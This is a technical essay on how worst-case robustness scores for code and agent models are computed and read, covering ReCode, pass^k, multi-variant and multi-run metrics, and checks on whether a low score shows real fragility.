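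The three scores can also disagree about which model is better. CodeGen-2B-mono solved 20 HumanEval tasks on every docstring variant, one fewer than the 16B model. But it solved only 38 on the original prompts, so its Robust Drop was 47%, compared with 58% for the 16B model. The larger model therefore does better on robust pass but worse on Robust Drop. ReCode recommends reporting all three scores.

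### All versions of all transformations

The scores in the table are stricter than the label s = 5 suggests. To pass a task in the docstring category, the model must solve all five versions of every random transformation and the single version of every deterministic one, for a total of 38 correct answers.

Category scores are therefore hard to compare. A model must give 10 correct answers per task in the format category and 38 in the docstring category, so format changes would look less harmful even if each change did the same damage.

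Inserting dead code, such as a loop that runs zero times or a condition that is never true, causes nearly all of the drop in the syntax category's score. CodeGen-16B-mono's robust pass on HumanEval is 0.159 for dead code alone, the same as for the whole category. For each of the other five syntax transformations, it is between 0.470 and 0.537, compared with 0.549 on the original prompts.

ReCode concludes that code models are most sensitive to syntax changes, but its breakdown supports a narrower claim, that inserting dead code badly hurts their performance. In one failure, the inserted block ended the prompt, and the model wrote an empty line and stopped.

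The function-name transformations on MBPP show the opposite pattern. CodeGen-16B-mono's original score is 0.407, and its scores under each of the six transformations alone range from 0.384 to 0.412, so no single transformation lowers the score by more than about two points. When all six must pass, the score is 0.279, almost 13 points below the original. Each transformation makes the model fail a few different tasks, and the all-must-pass rule counts all of those failures.

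A long enough list of harmless changes can produce an alarming category score. Evaluators who publish a category score should also publish the score for each transformation, as ReCode does in its appendix.

### Why five versions?

Adding versions can lower robust pass but never raise it. With greedy decoding, each prompt has a fixed result. If q is the chance that the model solves a randomly generated version of a task, then robust pass on s versions with one run each is the average of q^s over tasks. This is the formula for pass^k with versions in place of runs.

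As s grows, the score therefore falls towards the share of tasks on which the model solves every version the transformation can produce. A deterministic transformation produces only one version, so s does not affect the score.

ReCode measured the effect of s, the number of versions, by raising it from 1 to 10 for CodeGen-16B-mono. Robust Drop and Robust Relative increased and began to level off. The increase was larger for docstrings and syntax, where more changes are possible. Because the compute needed for evaluation grows in proportion to s, ReCode used five versions as a compromise. For docstrings, going from five to ten would have raised the number of prompts per task from 38 to 73.

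Five is a reasonable choice for that budget, but it has no special significance. Comparing a score at s = 5 with someone else's at s = 3 or s = 10 makes one model look more or less robust just because the number of versions differs.

Another ReCode experiment suggests that the number of transformations matters more than the number of versions of each, at least for docstrings. The experiment used one version of each transformation and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.2. With one sample per prompt, the Robust Drop for docstrings was 55%, close to the 58% for five versions with greedy decoding. For syntax, it was 61% with one version and 71% with five.

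For function names, the drop was larger with one version (36%) than with five (30%). Extra versions can't raise a worst-case score, so the difference is probably due to chance in the sampling.

### Credit for three versions out of five

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* extended ReCode's method to Java, C++ and JavaScript. It also used much stricter unit tests, averaging more than 700 per problem, compared with about seven in the standard set. Four of the six models tested are from the InCoder and CodeGen families. The other two, Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, are newer and have about seven billion parameters each, but they date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current models.

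The study reports robust pass for five versions and adds a more lenient score, which counts a task as solved if at least three of the five versions pass. The lenient score gives partial credit over variants, as G-Pass@k does over runs.

| Model and language | Original | Docstring, 5 of 5 | Docstring, 3 of 5 | Function name, 5 of 5 | Function name, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder, Java | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
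| Magicoder, C++ | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Magicoder, JavaScript | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, C++ | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, JavaScript | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Most of the drop in score disappears when a model must pass only three of the five variants instead of all five. When function names are changed, Magicoder's Java score drops 12 points if all five variants must pass, but only one point if three must pass. Many of the tasks that fail the stricter test therefore fail on only one or two variants.

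A three-of-five score can also be higher than the original score, as it is for Magicoder on JavaScript function names. The study takes some of these gains as a sign that rewording a prompt can help, but the three-of-five rule can produce them even when rewording has no effect. If the model solves each version of a task with a probability of 0.9, it solves at least three of five 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time at a probability of 0.1. The rule raises the pass rate on tasks the model solves more than half the time and lowers it on tasks it solves less than half the time, so it will raise the score on a benchmark with many fairly easy tasks.

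The strict scores are hard to compare with ReCode's, partly because the two combine the transformations in a category differently. Magicoder's robust pass for Java syntax is 0.57 in the summary table, which is an average over six transformations. Its other Java scores are averages too. ReCode counts a task only if the model passes it under every transformation. Magicoder scores 0.04 on the dead code transformation alone, so its syntax score under ReCode's rule could be no higher than 0.04.

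The dead-code score may partly reflect a flaw in the prompts. The study's JavaScript example inserts a "while (false)" loop. Java compilers reject such a loop because its contents are unreachable, so if the Java prompts contained the same loop, no continuation could have compiled.

The study describes its decoding as greedy but sets the temperature to 0.2. It also makes five versions even for deterministic transformations, so the model may receive the same text five times and give different answers. For those transformations, the five-of-five score is pass^5 on one changed prompt. The model needs only a single success on the original prompt, which makes the drop look larger.

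The stricter, extended unit tests made little difference. Magicoder's Robust Drop for Java docstrings was 30% with the standard tests and 33% with the extended ones.

Larger models weren't reliably more robust either. On perturbed Java docstrings, the score of CodeGen's multilingual model dropped by 56% at two billion parameters and by 66% at six billion. This is weak evidence, since the robust-pass scores were 0.06 and 0.05, a difference of perhaps two tasks.

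The researchers also tried to counter the changes by having Magicoder correct the docstrings before writing the code. This helped only slightly with simple changes such as typos, and it sometimes made the results worse when the changes affected word choice.

### Which kinds of change do the most harm?

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, repeated ReCode's experiments, adding two newer model families (CodeLlama and Llama 3) and six perturbations from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models. Their main idea was to sort perturbations by size (characters, words or whole sentences) and by target (code, task description or comments).

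The models were most robust to changes to whole sentences and least robust to changes to words. Results for changes to single characters were mixed. In some tests Llama 3, a general-purpose model, was more robust than CodeLlama, which Meta trained specifically for code.

Models plausibly handle sentence-level changes better than word-level ones, since a paraphrase is more likely than a clumsy synonym to read like something a person would write. But under a worst-case rule, the scores also depend on how many versions each kind of change gets. In ReCode's setup, translating a docstring into German and back gives one version, while swapping in synonyms gives five, so the synonyms have five chances to cause a failure. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono scored 0.244 for back-translation and 0.201 for synonyms. The extra versions could explain a gap that small. Comparing the average success on single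 versions would show whether they do.

Liu and Foundjem's team left out another model, CodeT5, because all of its scores were zero. Robust Drop is undefined for such a model because it divides by the original score. Robust Relative would be zero, the best possible value, because the model fails every problem, so its results never change.

### When answers get grades

When each variant is marked 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, as with unit tests, requiring every variant to pass is the same as taking the lowest mark, since the lowest mark is 1 only when all of them are. The same rule works for grades between 0 and 1, which an evaluator may prefer for an essay or a piece of advice. A task's worst-case score is its lowest grade across the variants, and the benchmark score is the average of these lowest grades across tasks. Taking the highest grade for each task instead gives the counterpart of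 best-of-k.

If a model's answers to three wordings of a request score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the worst result is 0.3, the average is 0.67 and the best is 0.9. RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, reports the worst, average and best results across eleven prompts for each request.

The score can depend on whether the evaluator first averages over tasks or first takes the minimum over wordings. In the five-task example, every wording averages 0.6 across the tasks, so the worst wording also scores 0.6. Taking the minimum for each task first gives 0.4. A user who chose the worst single template and used it for every task would get 0.6, while a user would get 0.4 only by happening to pick the worst wording for each task, which is much less likely.

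Grader mistakes also tend to make the minimum grade too low, because it often comes from an answer that the grader marked too harshly. Suppose ten answers are equally good and each grade has a random error, uniformly distributed between -0.1 and 0.1. In the long run, the average grade is correct, but the lowest of the ten is too low by about 0.08 on average.

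## What changes when variants and repeated runs are combined?

*ReCode* took one answer per prompt in its main results, so each outcome table had a row for every variant but only one column. Running the model several times on each variant adds a column for each run. An evaluator can then require success on all variants or any variant, and in all runs or any run. The order of these requirements matters, because requiring one run position where every variant succeeds is stricter than requiring each variant to succeed at least once.

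### Two wordings, three runs each

Suppose a task has two wordings, A and B. A model succeeds on A with probability 0.9 and on B with probability 0.5, and it gets three independent runs on each. These hypothetical probabilities determine the scores below.

| The task passes if | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| every variant succeeds on every run (all-variants-all-runs) | 0.9³ × 0.5³ | 0.09 |
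| both variants succeed at one or more run positions (robust pass) | 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)³ | 0.83 |
| each variant succeeds at least once | (1 − 0.1³) × (1 − 0.5³) | 0.87 |
| any run of any variant succeeds | 1 − 0.1³ × 0.5³ | above 0.999 |

Average success is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.70.

The all-variants-all-runs score is the product of six success probabilities. Robust pass is calculated by column. Both wordings succeed at a given run position with probability 0.45, so at least one fails with probability 0.55, and this happens at all three positions with probability 0.55³, about 0.17. The third score is calculated by row. Three runs of A all fail with probability 0.001 and three runs of B with probability 0.125, so A has at least one success with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.875. For the last score, a miss requires all six runs to fail.

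For s variants with success probabilities p₁ to p_s and k runs of each, the formulas are:

- all-variants-all-runs: (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_s)^k
- robust pass: 1 − (1 − p₁ · p₂ · … · p_s)^k
- each variant at least once: [1 − (1 − p₁)^k] · … · [1 − (1 − p_s)^k]
- any success: 1 − [(1 − p₁) · … · (1 − p_s)]^k

The four scores fall in the same order for every model, whether or not the runs are independent. If every entry in the outcome table is 1, then some column (a run) is all 1s. If some column is all 1s, then every row (a variant) contains a 1, and so the table does too. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, if the model succeeds on variant A only in run 1 and on variant B only in run 2, each variant has a success but no column is all 1s. Tables like this account for the gap between 0.83 and 0.87.

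Average success is always between the all-variants-all-runs score and the any-success score, but it can be higher or lower than either of the other two scores. Here robust pass is well above the average, even though its name suggests a stricter measure.

Swapping the roles of rows and columns gives two more scores. The probability that at least one wording succeeds on all three runs is 0.76. The probability that every run position has at least one successful wording, not necessarily the same one each time, is 0.86. A phrase like "worst case over prompts, best of three" is ambiguous because it fits both robust pass and the each-variant-at-least-once score.

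### Raising k makes robust pass more lenient

Robust pass and the all-variants-all-runs score both treat a whole column as a single run, which succeeds here with probability 0.45. Robust pass is pass@k over columns, the probability that at least one of k columns succeeds, while the all-variants-all-runs score is pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. As k grows, robust pass therefore rises and the all-variants-all-runs score falls.

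| k | Robust pass | All variants, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |

With k above 1, robust pass requires success on every wording, but only one of the k attempts at each wording has to succeed. Enough attempts can therefore make almost any model look robust. A model with a 50% chance of success on each of five wordings has a robust pass of 3% at k = 1 and 96% at k = 7.

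ReCode tested larger values of k in its low-temperature experiment, which used one version of each transformation (s = 1) and 100 samples per prompt. Robust pass rose with k, but Robust Drop, the relative loss from the original prompts, stayed about the same because ordinary pass@k rose in similar proportion.

The formula doesn't guarantee that stability. If the original prompt in the example also has a success probability of 0.9, Robust Drop falls from 50% at k = 1 to 17% at k = 3. The low temperature may explain ReCode's result, since extra attempts then solve few additional tasks under either score.

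Robust Relative is the share of tasks whose result changes. For k above 1, *ReCode* calculates it by adding the chance that at least one of k run positions shows a loss compared with the original prompt and the chance that at least one shows a gain. A task can count under both, so the score can exceed 100%.

If an original prompt and one variant each have a 50% chance of success, the rewording has no effect. At any run position, there is still a 25% chance of a loss, where only the original succeeds, and a 25% chance of a gain, where only the variant succeeds. Robust Relative is therefore 50% at k = 1 and 189% at k = 10, entirely because of sampling. It also increased with k in ReCode's experiment.

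ReCode gives no result with both s and k above 1 in its main text or appendix. Even at s = 1, though, the docstring score seems to require success under all ten transformations, since CodeGen-16B-mono's 0.14 on HumanEval is lower than its score for any one of them. If so, the test of k did combine a group of variants with repeated runs, but not several versions of the same transformation.

### Which run belongs with which?

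Robust pass compares the first run of A with the first run of B, the second with the second, and so on. But these runs have nothing in common except their position in a file. Suppose the model runs twice on each wording and gets these results:

| Variant | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

No column is all 1s, so robust pass at k = 1 is 0. If the evaluator had saved B's runs in the opposite order, the first column would be all 1s and the score would be 0.5, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

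Multiplying the two success rates avoids the problem. Each wording succeeded on half its runs, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is also the average score over the two possible orders. For k = 1, the average over all orders always equals the product of the observed success rates.

With more runs, the effect on a task is smaller but still visible. If A succeeds on eight runs out of ten and B on five, their successes can overlap at three, four or five positions. Robust pass at k = 1 is then 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, while the product of the two success rates is 0.4. At k = 3, the same runs give 0.71, 0.83 or 0.92, depending on their order.

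For any k, the average over all orders has an exact formula. If c_j is the number of successes in n runs of variant j, it is

Σ (−1)^(m+1) · C(k, m) · [C(c₁, m) / C(n, m)] · … · [C(c_s, m) / C(n, m)], summed over m from 1 to k

This formula comes from expanding 1 − (1 − p₁ · … · p_s)^k and replacing each power of a success probability with its counting estimate. For two variants with eight and five successes in ten runs each, it gives 0.82 at k = 3. Instead of using the formula, an evaluator can shuffle each row many times and average the results.

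Chance pairings raise some tasks' scores and lower others, so these effects largely cancel out in a benchmark average. They matter more in a small benchmark or in a list of the tasks that a model "robustly" solves.

Pairing runs across variants makes sense when they share a condition that could affect their results. For example, an evaluator might run all the variants against the same snapshot of a website, then repeat the whole set on another day, so that each column represents one day's conditions. Reusing a decoding seed is a weaker connection, because the same random numbers can select different words when the prompts differ.

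The other scores in the first table don't have this problem, because reordering a row changes neither the number of successes in it nor whether it contains a failure.

### Every variant on every run

The all-variants-all-runs score requires success on all k runs of each of a task's s variants, or s × k successes per task. If n runs of each variant are available and c_j of the runs on variant j succeed, the counting estimate for one task is the product of C(c_j, k) / C(n, k) over the variants.

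Requiring success on every run of every variant quickly becomes hard to satisfy. With five variants and five runs of each, a model needs 25 successes to pass a task. A model that succeeds on 95% of runs, whatever the task or wording, would pass 28% of the tasks. ReCode's docstring category has 38 changed prompts per task, so five runs of each would require 190 successes, and a model with a 99% success rate would pass about 15% of the tasks.

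Even with the total number of successes fixed, the score depends on how the evaluator divides the runs between wordings. Suppose half the possible wordings of a task are like A, with a success probability of 0.9, and half are like B, at 0.5. An evaluator picks wordings at random and requires six successes:

| Design | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| One wording, six runs | 0.27 |
| Two wordings, three runs each | 0.18 |
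| Six wordings, one run each | 0.12 |

Repeating an easy wording usually produces another success, whereas each new wording might be a hard one. A score of "six out of six" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wordings.

### Repetition, rewording and tool faults together

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, varies three conditions of an agent test: the number of repeated runs (k), the strength of the rewording (ε) and the intensity of faults in the agent's tools (λ). The benchmark's score for each combination is

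R(k, ε, λ) = pass^k on tasks reworded at strength ε, with tool faults at intensity λ, averaged over tasks

These values, plotted against the three settings, form what Gupta calls a reliability surface. The tasks involve scheduling meetings, booking flights, handling support tickets and shopping online. A run succeeds if the system ends in the right state, so an agent can take a different route when the wording changes and still succeed.

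At ε = 0.1, the request uses synonyms or different date formats, or gives its conditions in another order. At ε = 0.2, it may also include irrelevant details or corrections, or be fully paraphrased. Setting λ to 0.2 makes about one tool call in six go wrong, for example through a timeout, a rate-limit error or incomplete data.

The experiment covered 20 tasks, three rewording strengths, two fault levels and two runs per combination. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both models from 2024, so the scores are dated. Each model ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures.

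R combines repetition with rewording by requiring both runs to succeed at one rewording strength. It isn't an all-variants-all-runs score, because no score in the benchmark requires the agent to solve the same task at several strengths.

In Gupta's headline result, Gemini's score falls from 96.88% without rewording to 88.12% at ε = 0.2. Each setting had 160 runs, and the percentages match 155 and 141 successes. They are average success rates, pooled over both fault levels and both agent designs. The abstract calls the higher one pass@1, but the plot of the surface labels the same 96.88% as pass^2 with no faults. A single point on that surface has only 40 pairs of runs, so its pass^2 can change only in steps of 2.5 points and can't equal 96.88%.

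The run counts do limit the possible values of pass^2. The 160 runs form 80 pairs. Without rewording, five runs failed, which would make three to five pairs fail, so pass^2 was between 93.8% and 96.3%. At ε = 0.2, 19 runs failed, which would make 10 to 19 pairs fail, so pass^2 was between 76.3% and 87.5%. Pass^2 could therefore have fallen by anywhere from 6 to 20 points, compared with the published fall of about 9 points in average success.

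A separate test applied one type of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each. Gupta concludes that rate limits reduce success the most, but agents succeeded on 75 runs with rate limits and 77 with a mixture of faults. A difference of two runs is too small to support that conclusion.

The best reason to vary everything together is to find interactions, such as rewording doing more harm when tools are also failing. The published results don't settle whether such interactions occur. The headline figures average over the fault levels, and the 84.0% given for rewording and faults combined doesn't match any whole number of successes in the stated design.

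Gupta also summarizes the surface by its volume, which is 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion with Gemini. By the published definition, a perfect agent's volume is the largest k minus 1. It would be 1 in a test with up to two runs and 7 with up to eight, so volumes from tests with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

### Separate scores for consistency and robustness

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the effects of repeated runs and rewordings separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks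 because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each task's outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the agent's observed success rate over five runs. The score is 1 whether the agent succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

This metric is closely related to pass^k. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4(p̂ − p̂²), averaging over tasks gives

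outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (average success − pass^2)

where pass^2 is the plug-in estimate. A score of 0.55 means that about 11 percentage points separate the chance of one success from the chance of two in a row. With only five runs, the metric is slightly generous, because an agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

An earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that publishes the framework's results. The old score measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which equals pass^5 plus the share of tasks that no run solved. That quantity is meaningful, but the team wanted a score that changes smoothly.

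For the five-run test, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. For those models, the metric measures only the variation that remains without random sampling, such as rounding differences between batches on a server. Reasoning models kept their default settings because users can't change their temperature. The researchers acknowledge that agents might be less consistent at the temperatures that give the best accuracy.

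To measure robustness to rewording, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is

prompt robustness = accuracy on the paraphrases / accuracy on the original prompts, with a maximum of 1

Two similar ratios cover tool faults and changes to the agent's environment, such as renamed data fields. All three compare averages over the whole benchmark, and none requires an agent to solve a task under every wording.

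Most models handled faults and environment changes well, but prompt robustness varied more between models, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request is less likely to cause trouble on τ-bench because the set of actions is limited. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

The tracker's table shows how far the separate scores can diverge:

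| Rank on the tracker | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | All robustness metrics | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 62.2% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The seventh-ranked agent has the lowest outcome consistency of the 15 agents but the highest prompt robustness. Paraphrasing the prompt hardly changes its average accuracy, but the agent often gets different results when it repeats a task. The last-ranked agent is among the more consistent ones, mainly because it fails so often.

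Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score, and prompt robustness is one of three equal parts of the robustness score, so each contributes only a ninth of the total. If the seventh-ranked agent's outcome consistency fell from 0.55 to zero, its overall reliability would drop from 0.80 to 0.74.

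Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because good results elsewhere could hide rare but serious failures. The average can still hide less serious weaknesses. The agents ranked seventh and eighth both score 0.80, although one is much less consistent and the other is more sensitive to paraphrasing. The researchers advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application.

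### One combined number or several?

Separate scores still miss failures that become visible only when an evaluator compares wordings task by task. Consider two imaginary agents, each with two tasks and two wordings, where A is the original wording:

| Agent | Task 1, wording A | Task 1, wording B | Task 2, wording A | Task 2, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | always succeeds | always succeeds | always fails | always fails |
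| Y | always succeeds | always fails | always fails | always succeeds |

Suppose agents X and Y each attempt two tasks under wordings A and B, and repeating a prompt never changes the result. X solves one task under both wordings and never solves the other. Y solves one task only under A and the other only under B. Both agents have perfect outcome consistency because their results don't change between runs, and perfect prompt robustness because their average accuracy is 50% on either wording. But when a task counts as solved only if the agent succeeds on every wording and every run, X scores 50% and Y scores 0%.

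A combined score has the opposite weakness, because agents that fail for different reasons can get similar scores. A third agent, Z, has a 50% chance of success on every run of either wording. With three runs of each, its all-variants-all-runs score is 1.6%, almost as low as Y's. Outcome consistency distinguishes the two, since running Z again will often produce a success, whereas Y will fail on the same wording every time.

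The all-variants-all-runs score is the better headline figure for claiming that an agent solves the same tasks regardless of wording or luck. It should appear with the number of variants and runs and the average success for each variant. The Princeton metrics are more useful for finding out what is wrong, but they can't support that claim alone. An average of those metrics, or the volume of a surface, is the least informative choice because a strong result on one measure can offset a weak result on another.

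Evaluators can avoid much of this choice by publishing the number of successes and runs for every variant of every task. Readers can then estimate all four scores in the first table from those counts, using the average over orders for robust pass. For HumanEval with ReCode's 38 docstring variants, this means 6,232 pairs of numbers, which fit in a small spreadsheet.

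## Does a low worst-case score show that a model is fragile?

A low all-variants score can mean that the model is sensitive to rewording, but it can also come from chance, from variants that are harder than the original, or from variants that have no correct solution. An evaluator needs to rule out these other causes before calling a model fragile.

### Ten chances to fail

Suppose a model solves every version of every task with probability 0.9, regardless of wording. With one run on each of ten variants, it would solve all ten for only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the tasks. That looks like a large drop from its 90% score on the original prompts, and *ReCode*'s Robust Drop would be 61%.

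To check whether rewording lowers the score, the evaluator runs the original prompt m times at the same settings, where m is the number of variants, and compares its pass^m with the all-variants score. Here both are 35%, so rewording has not lowered the score. The evaluator calculates pass^m for each task before averaging, so the comparison also accounts for differences in task difficulty.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting three accuracies over paraphrases: success on all of them, average success, and success on at least one. It calls the first "reliable capability". These accuracies need the control too, because the model above would score 35%, 90% and almost 100% on ten paraphrases even if paraphrasing had no effect.

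When the all-variants score is lower than the control, the variants may be harder on average, or some may be much harder than others. Let p be the success probability on the original prompt, q₁ to q_m the probabilities on the variants, and q̄ their average. For one task,

p^m − q₁ · … · q_m = (p^m − q̄^m) + (q̄^m − q₁ · … · q_m)

The first bracket measures the change in average difficulty and can be negative if the variants are easier. The second measures how uneven the variants are. It is at least zero, because a product of m numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal.

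The control isn't very sensitive to differences between variants. Suppose the model succeeds with probability 0.95 on nine variants and 0.45 on the tenth, so the average is still 0.9. The all-variants score is 28%, only seven points below the control's 35%, even though the model fails on the tenth variant more than half the time. Running each variant several times would make that weakness obvious.

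Comparing the score with the control works even less well for a model that is already erratic. If p, the chance of success on each run, is 0.5, the chance that all ten control runs succeed is about 0.1%. A model that always solves five of the ten variants and never solves the other five scores zero, which is almost the same, even though it is extremely sensitive to wording.

At temperature 0, repeating the original prompt gives nearly the same answer every time, so pass^m is close to the ordinary pass rate and the whole gap looks like an effect of wording. In a sense it is, but much of the gap may come from borderline tasks, as with *ReCode*'s function-name changes.

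Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) give an example from Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. Asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, the model wrongly answered yes. It answered correctly when the question was all in capitals, and when it began with a capital but had no question mark. With both the initial capital and the question mark, the model was wrong again. Across seven models and three datasets, average accuracy on the variants was at most four points below accuracy on the original questions, but results on individual questions changed in both directions. That looks more like random variation than a consistent difficulty with rewording. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to sample answers to both the original and the variants at a temperature above zero.

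### Judges that disagree with themselves

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a version of this control on 25 judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. Each judge assessed the same 880 items twice under each of two wordings of the instruction, A and B. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same between A and B, then subtracted how often it stayed the same when the wording didn't change.

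The table shows four judges rating the coherence of summaries on a scale from one to five.

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on the same wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.8% | 100.0% | −33.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 79.2% | 99.8% | −20.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.2% | 90.4% | −7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.6% | 67.0% | −5.4 |

DeepSeek's model changes its rating on a third of the summaries even when the instruction stays the same, and rewording adds little to that. Without the third column, it would look like the model most sensitive to wording. Llama 3 8B has a similar score across wordings, but it always repeats its rating when the instruction is the same, so its disagreements must come from the wording.

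DeepSeek's small difference doesn't show that its model is robust, though. If a judge's verdicts already vary between runs with the same wording, rewording can reduce agreement by less, so random variation can hide a real effect of wording. In a pilot, a misconfigured decoding setting lowered same-wording agreement to 86.4% and hid the entire effect the study later found. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result where same-wording agreement is below 90%.

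In the remaining results, rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, by an average of 18 points for coherence, 6 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. The researchers had set two points as the smallest effect that matters in practice. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than that.

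So wording affects recent models by more than chance, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. JudgeSense measures how often verdicts agree, regardless of whether they are correct, and compares only two wordings per item. A benchmark that measures task success across ten variants would need its own control.

A different comparison can show whether one kind of change is worse than another. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares a targeted change to a prompt with a harmless paraphrase that alters a similar share of the words. In one analysis, it also samples the unchanged prompt repeatedly to measure how much the output varies without an edit. An equivalent test for an all-variants score would compare ten targeted changes with ten harmless paraphrases of similar size, so that both groups have the same number of chances to fail.

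### When some variants are harder

*DYNAMATH* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on mathematics questions with pictures, such as graphs and geometric figures. The study used 501 small programs, each generating new instances of one question by changing details such as numbers, shapes, colours or the type of function. Models were tested on ten instances per question at temperature 0. The models are now obsolete, but the study is useful here because it also repeated some of the prompts.

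GPT-4o solved 63.7% of the instances on average and solved all ten instances for 34.7% of the questions. If it had been equally likely to solve every instance, with independent results, the all-ten score would have been about 1%. If its result had always been the same for all ten instances of a question, the score would have been 63.7%. The actual score of 34.7% is well away from both.

Zou and colleagues collected five answers to each of 501 prompts to see how much of the drop from average to all-ten accuracy was due to chance. GPT-4o's answers matched its first answer 94.1% of the time. From this high agreement and the large drop in accuracy, the researchers concluded that the models lack robustness to changed conditions.

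The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one concerns a single repeat and the other requires ten successes. But we can calculate the lowest pass^10 GPT-4o could have had on repeats of the same instance. Two runs can differ in correctness only if their answers differ, which happens in 5.9% of pairs. In at most half of those pairs, or about 3% of all pairs, the first run succeeds and the second fails. Since 63.7% of first runs succeed, both runs succeed in at least 60.7% of pairs. After one success, the next run therefore succeeds at least 95% of the time.

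Each further success makes another more likely, because it suggests that the model solves the question reliably. The probability of ten successes in a row is therefore at least 0.637 × 0.954^9, or about 42%. This assumes that runs are independent and that the repeated prompts were about as hard as the full set.

| Model | Average | All ten instances | Agreement with first answer | Lowest possible pass^10 on one instance | Questions with consistent failures |
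|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 94.1% | 42% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 92.5% | 34% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 98.9% | 50% | 29.9% |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 50% | 28.3% |

Chance could therefore account for up to 22 of the 29 points that GPT-4o loses between its average and all-ten scores. The remaining seven must come from differences between instances. For the other three models, those differences account for at least 7, 22 and 25 points. (If the published agreement counts the first answer as matching itself, the lowest values fall to 37%, 29%, 49% and 49%, still above the all-ten scores.)

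The last column of the table gives more direct evidence. On 109 of the 501 questions, GPT-4o could solve some instances but gave the same wrong answer to another in all five or ten repeats. That is a third of the 327 questions on which it missed at least one instance. Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of these failures, although five repeats can't prove that the model can never solve an instance.

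The instances are different problems, so none of this shows that GPT-4o is sensitive to wording. One question shows a graph of f(x) = |x − a| and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. The graph has a sharp corner at x = a, so the answer is no if a is 0 and yes otherwise. GPT-4o consistently answered correctly on an instance with the corner at zero. On eight instances with the corner elsewhere, it got seven wrong because it still placed the corner at zero. It seems to have been making the same mistake throughout, which happened to give the right answer when the corner was at zero. Requiring success on every instance rightly removes credit for that coincidence, but the weakness is in reading graphs.

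Some instances also have harder arithmetic, which can make a person fail too. In an analysis of 169 questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed, 18.9% of the errors were mistakes in calculation. Zou and colleagues attribute these to the randomly generated numbers, which are less convenient than the ones people choose when they write a question by hand.

The study describes the variations as posing no challenge to humans, but it doesn't report how often people get all ten variants of a question right. Twenty students between them answered two variants of each question and averaged 77.3%. If every answer had independently had that chance of being correct, people would get all ten variants right for about 8% of questions. The real figure would probably be much higher, but without it nobody can say how much of the models' drop is unusual.

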